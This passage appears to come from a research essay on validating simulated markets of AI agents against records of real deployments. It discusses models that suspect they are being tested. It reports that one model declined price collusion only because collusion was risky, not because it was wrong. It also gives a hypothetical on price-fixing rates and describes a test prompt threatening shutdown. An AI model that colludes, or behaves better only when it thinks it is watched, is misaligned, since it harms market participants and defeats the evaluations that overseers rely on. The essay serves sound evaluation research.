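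A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse or better as a result. Andon Labs's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* explains that a model can excuse bad behavior if it thinks no real people are affected, but may also wonder what punishments the designers have programmed. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. Both behaved well in the test, but if their written reasons reflect their real ones, Opus 4.8 might collude in a market where it expected no punishment.

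These examples don't show how much suspicion changes behavior, because an unrealistic scenario could cause both the suspicion and the collusion. Comparing runs where the model mentions a simulation with runs where it doesn't has the same problem. Randomly varying the signs of a test while keeping the payoffs and relevant facts the same would be better. Suppose agents fix prices in 40% of runs when they think the market is simulated and 10% when they think it is real. If they suspect a simulation in half the runs, the overall rate will be 25%, which is wrong for both situations.

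The incentives may be unrealistic too. *Andon Labs*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, describes a competition in which the prompt threatened to shut down the less profitable agents. A company that would never threaten its agents this way needs to see the results without the threat.

### Records of real agents

Real deployments can reveal behavior that a simulation's designers didn't think to include. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. A simulation whose customers never tried this would not have exposed the weakness.

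Anthropic's *Project Deal* gives data on a market closer to BazaarBench. AI agents traded belongings for employees without consulting them during the experiment. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and employees exchanged goods according to one of them. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) reports that 69 employees took part, that the agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and that people with more advanced models got better deals. A researcher could simulate this market with the same models and compare the prices, number of deals and advantage of a better model with the real results. The comparison would reveal less about fraud between strangers because the participants were colleagues.

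For online communities, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues point to Moltbook, a social network of language-model agents that appeared outside the laboratory. To use it as a benchmark, researchers would need to know which model runs each account and how much of what it writes follows its owner's instructions. Otherwise, they could mistake the effects of those instructions for the agents' own behavior.

With such records, each of the older practices has something to compare against.

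| Practice | Comparison when the target is a group of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Real and simulated logs, mixed and unlabeled, for people who run such platforms to read |
| Docking | Coded agents with known strategies, or the best possible choices, in the same market |
| Replication | The published result, from a rebuilt market with the same dated model, prompt and tools |
| Sensitivity analysis | Runs with other simulated users, other orders of offers, other penalties and fewer signs of a test |
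| Pattern-oriented validation | Several patterns in deployed agents' logs, such as how many offers they read before buying, how often they cancel and how often they sell an item twice |

Platform logs are also incomplete. They record complaints and refunds, but not frauds that nobody noticed or any mistakes an agent would have made if users hadn't stepped in.

An undeployed model has no logs, but researchers can first simulate its predecessor, check the results against the predecessor's logs, and then put the new model into the same environment. If the simulation reproduces the predecessor's behavior, the simulated customers and rules are probably good enough for similar agents. The new model may still find a loophole that its predecessor never used, or detect the test more often.
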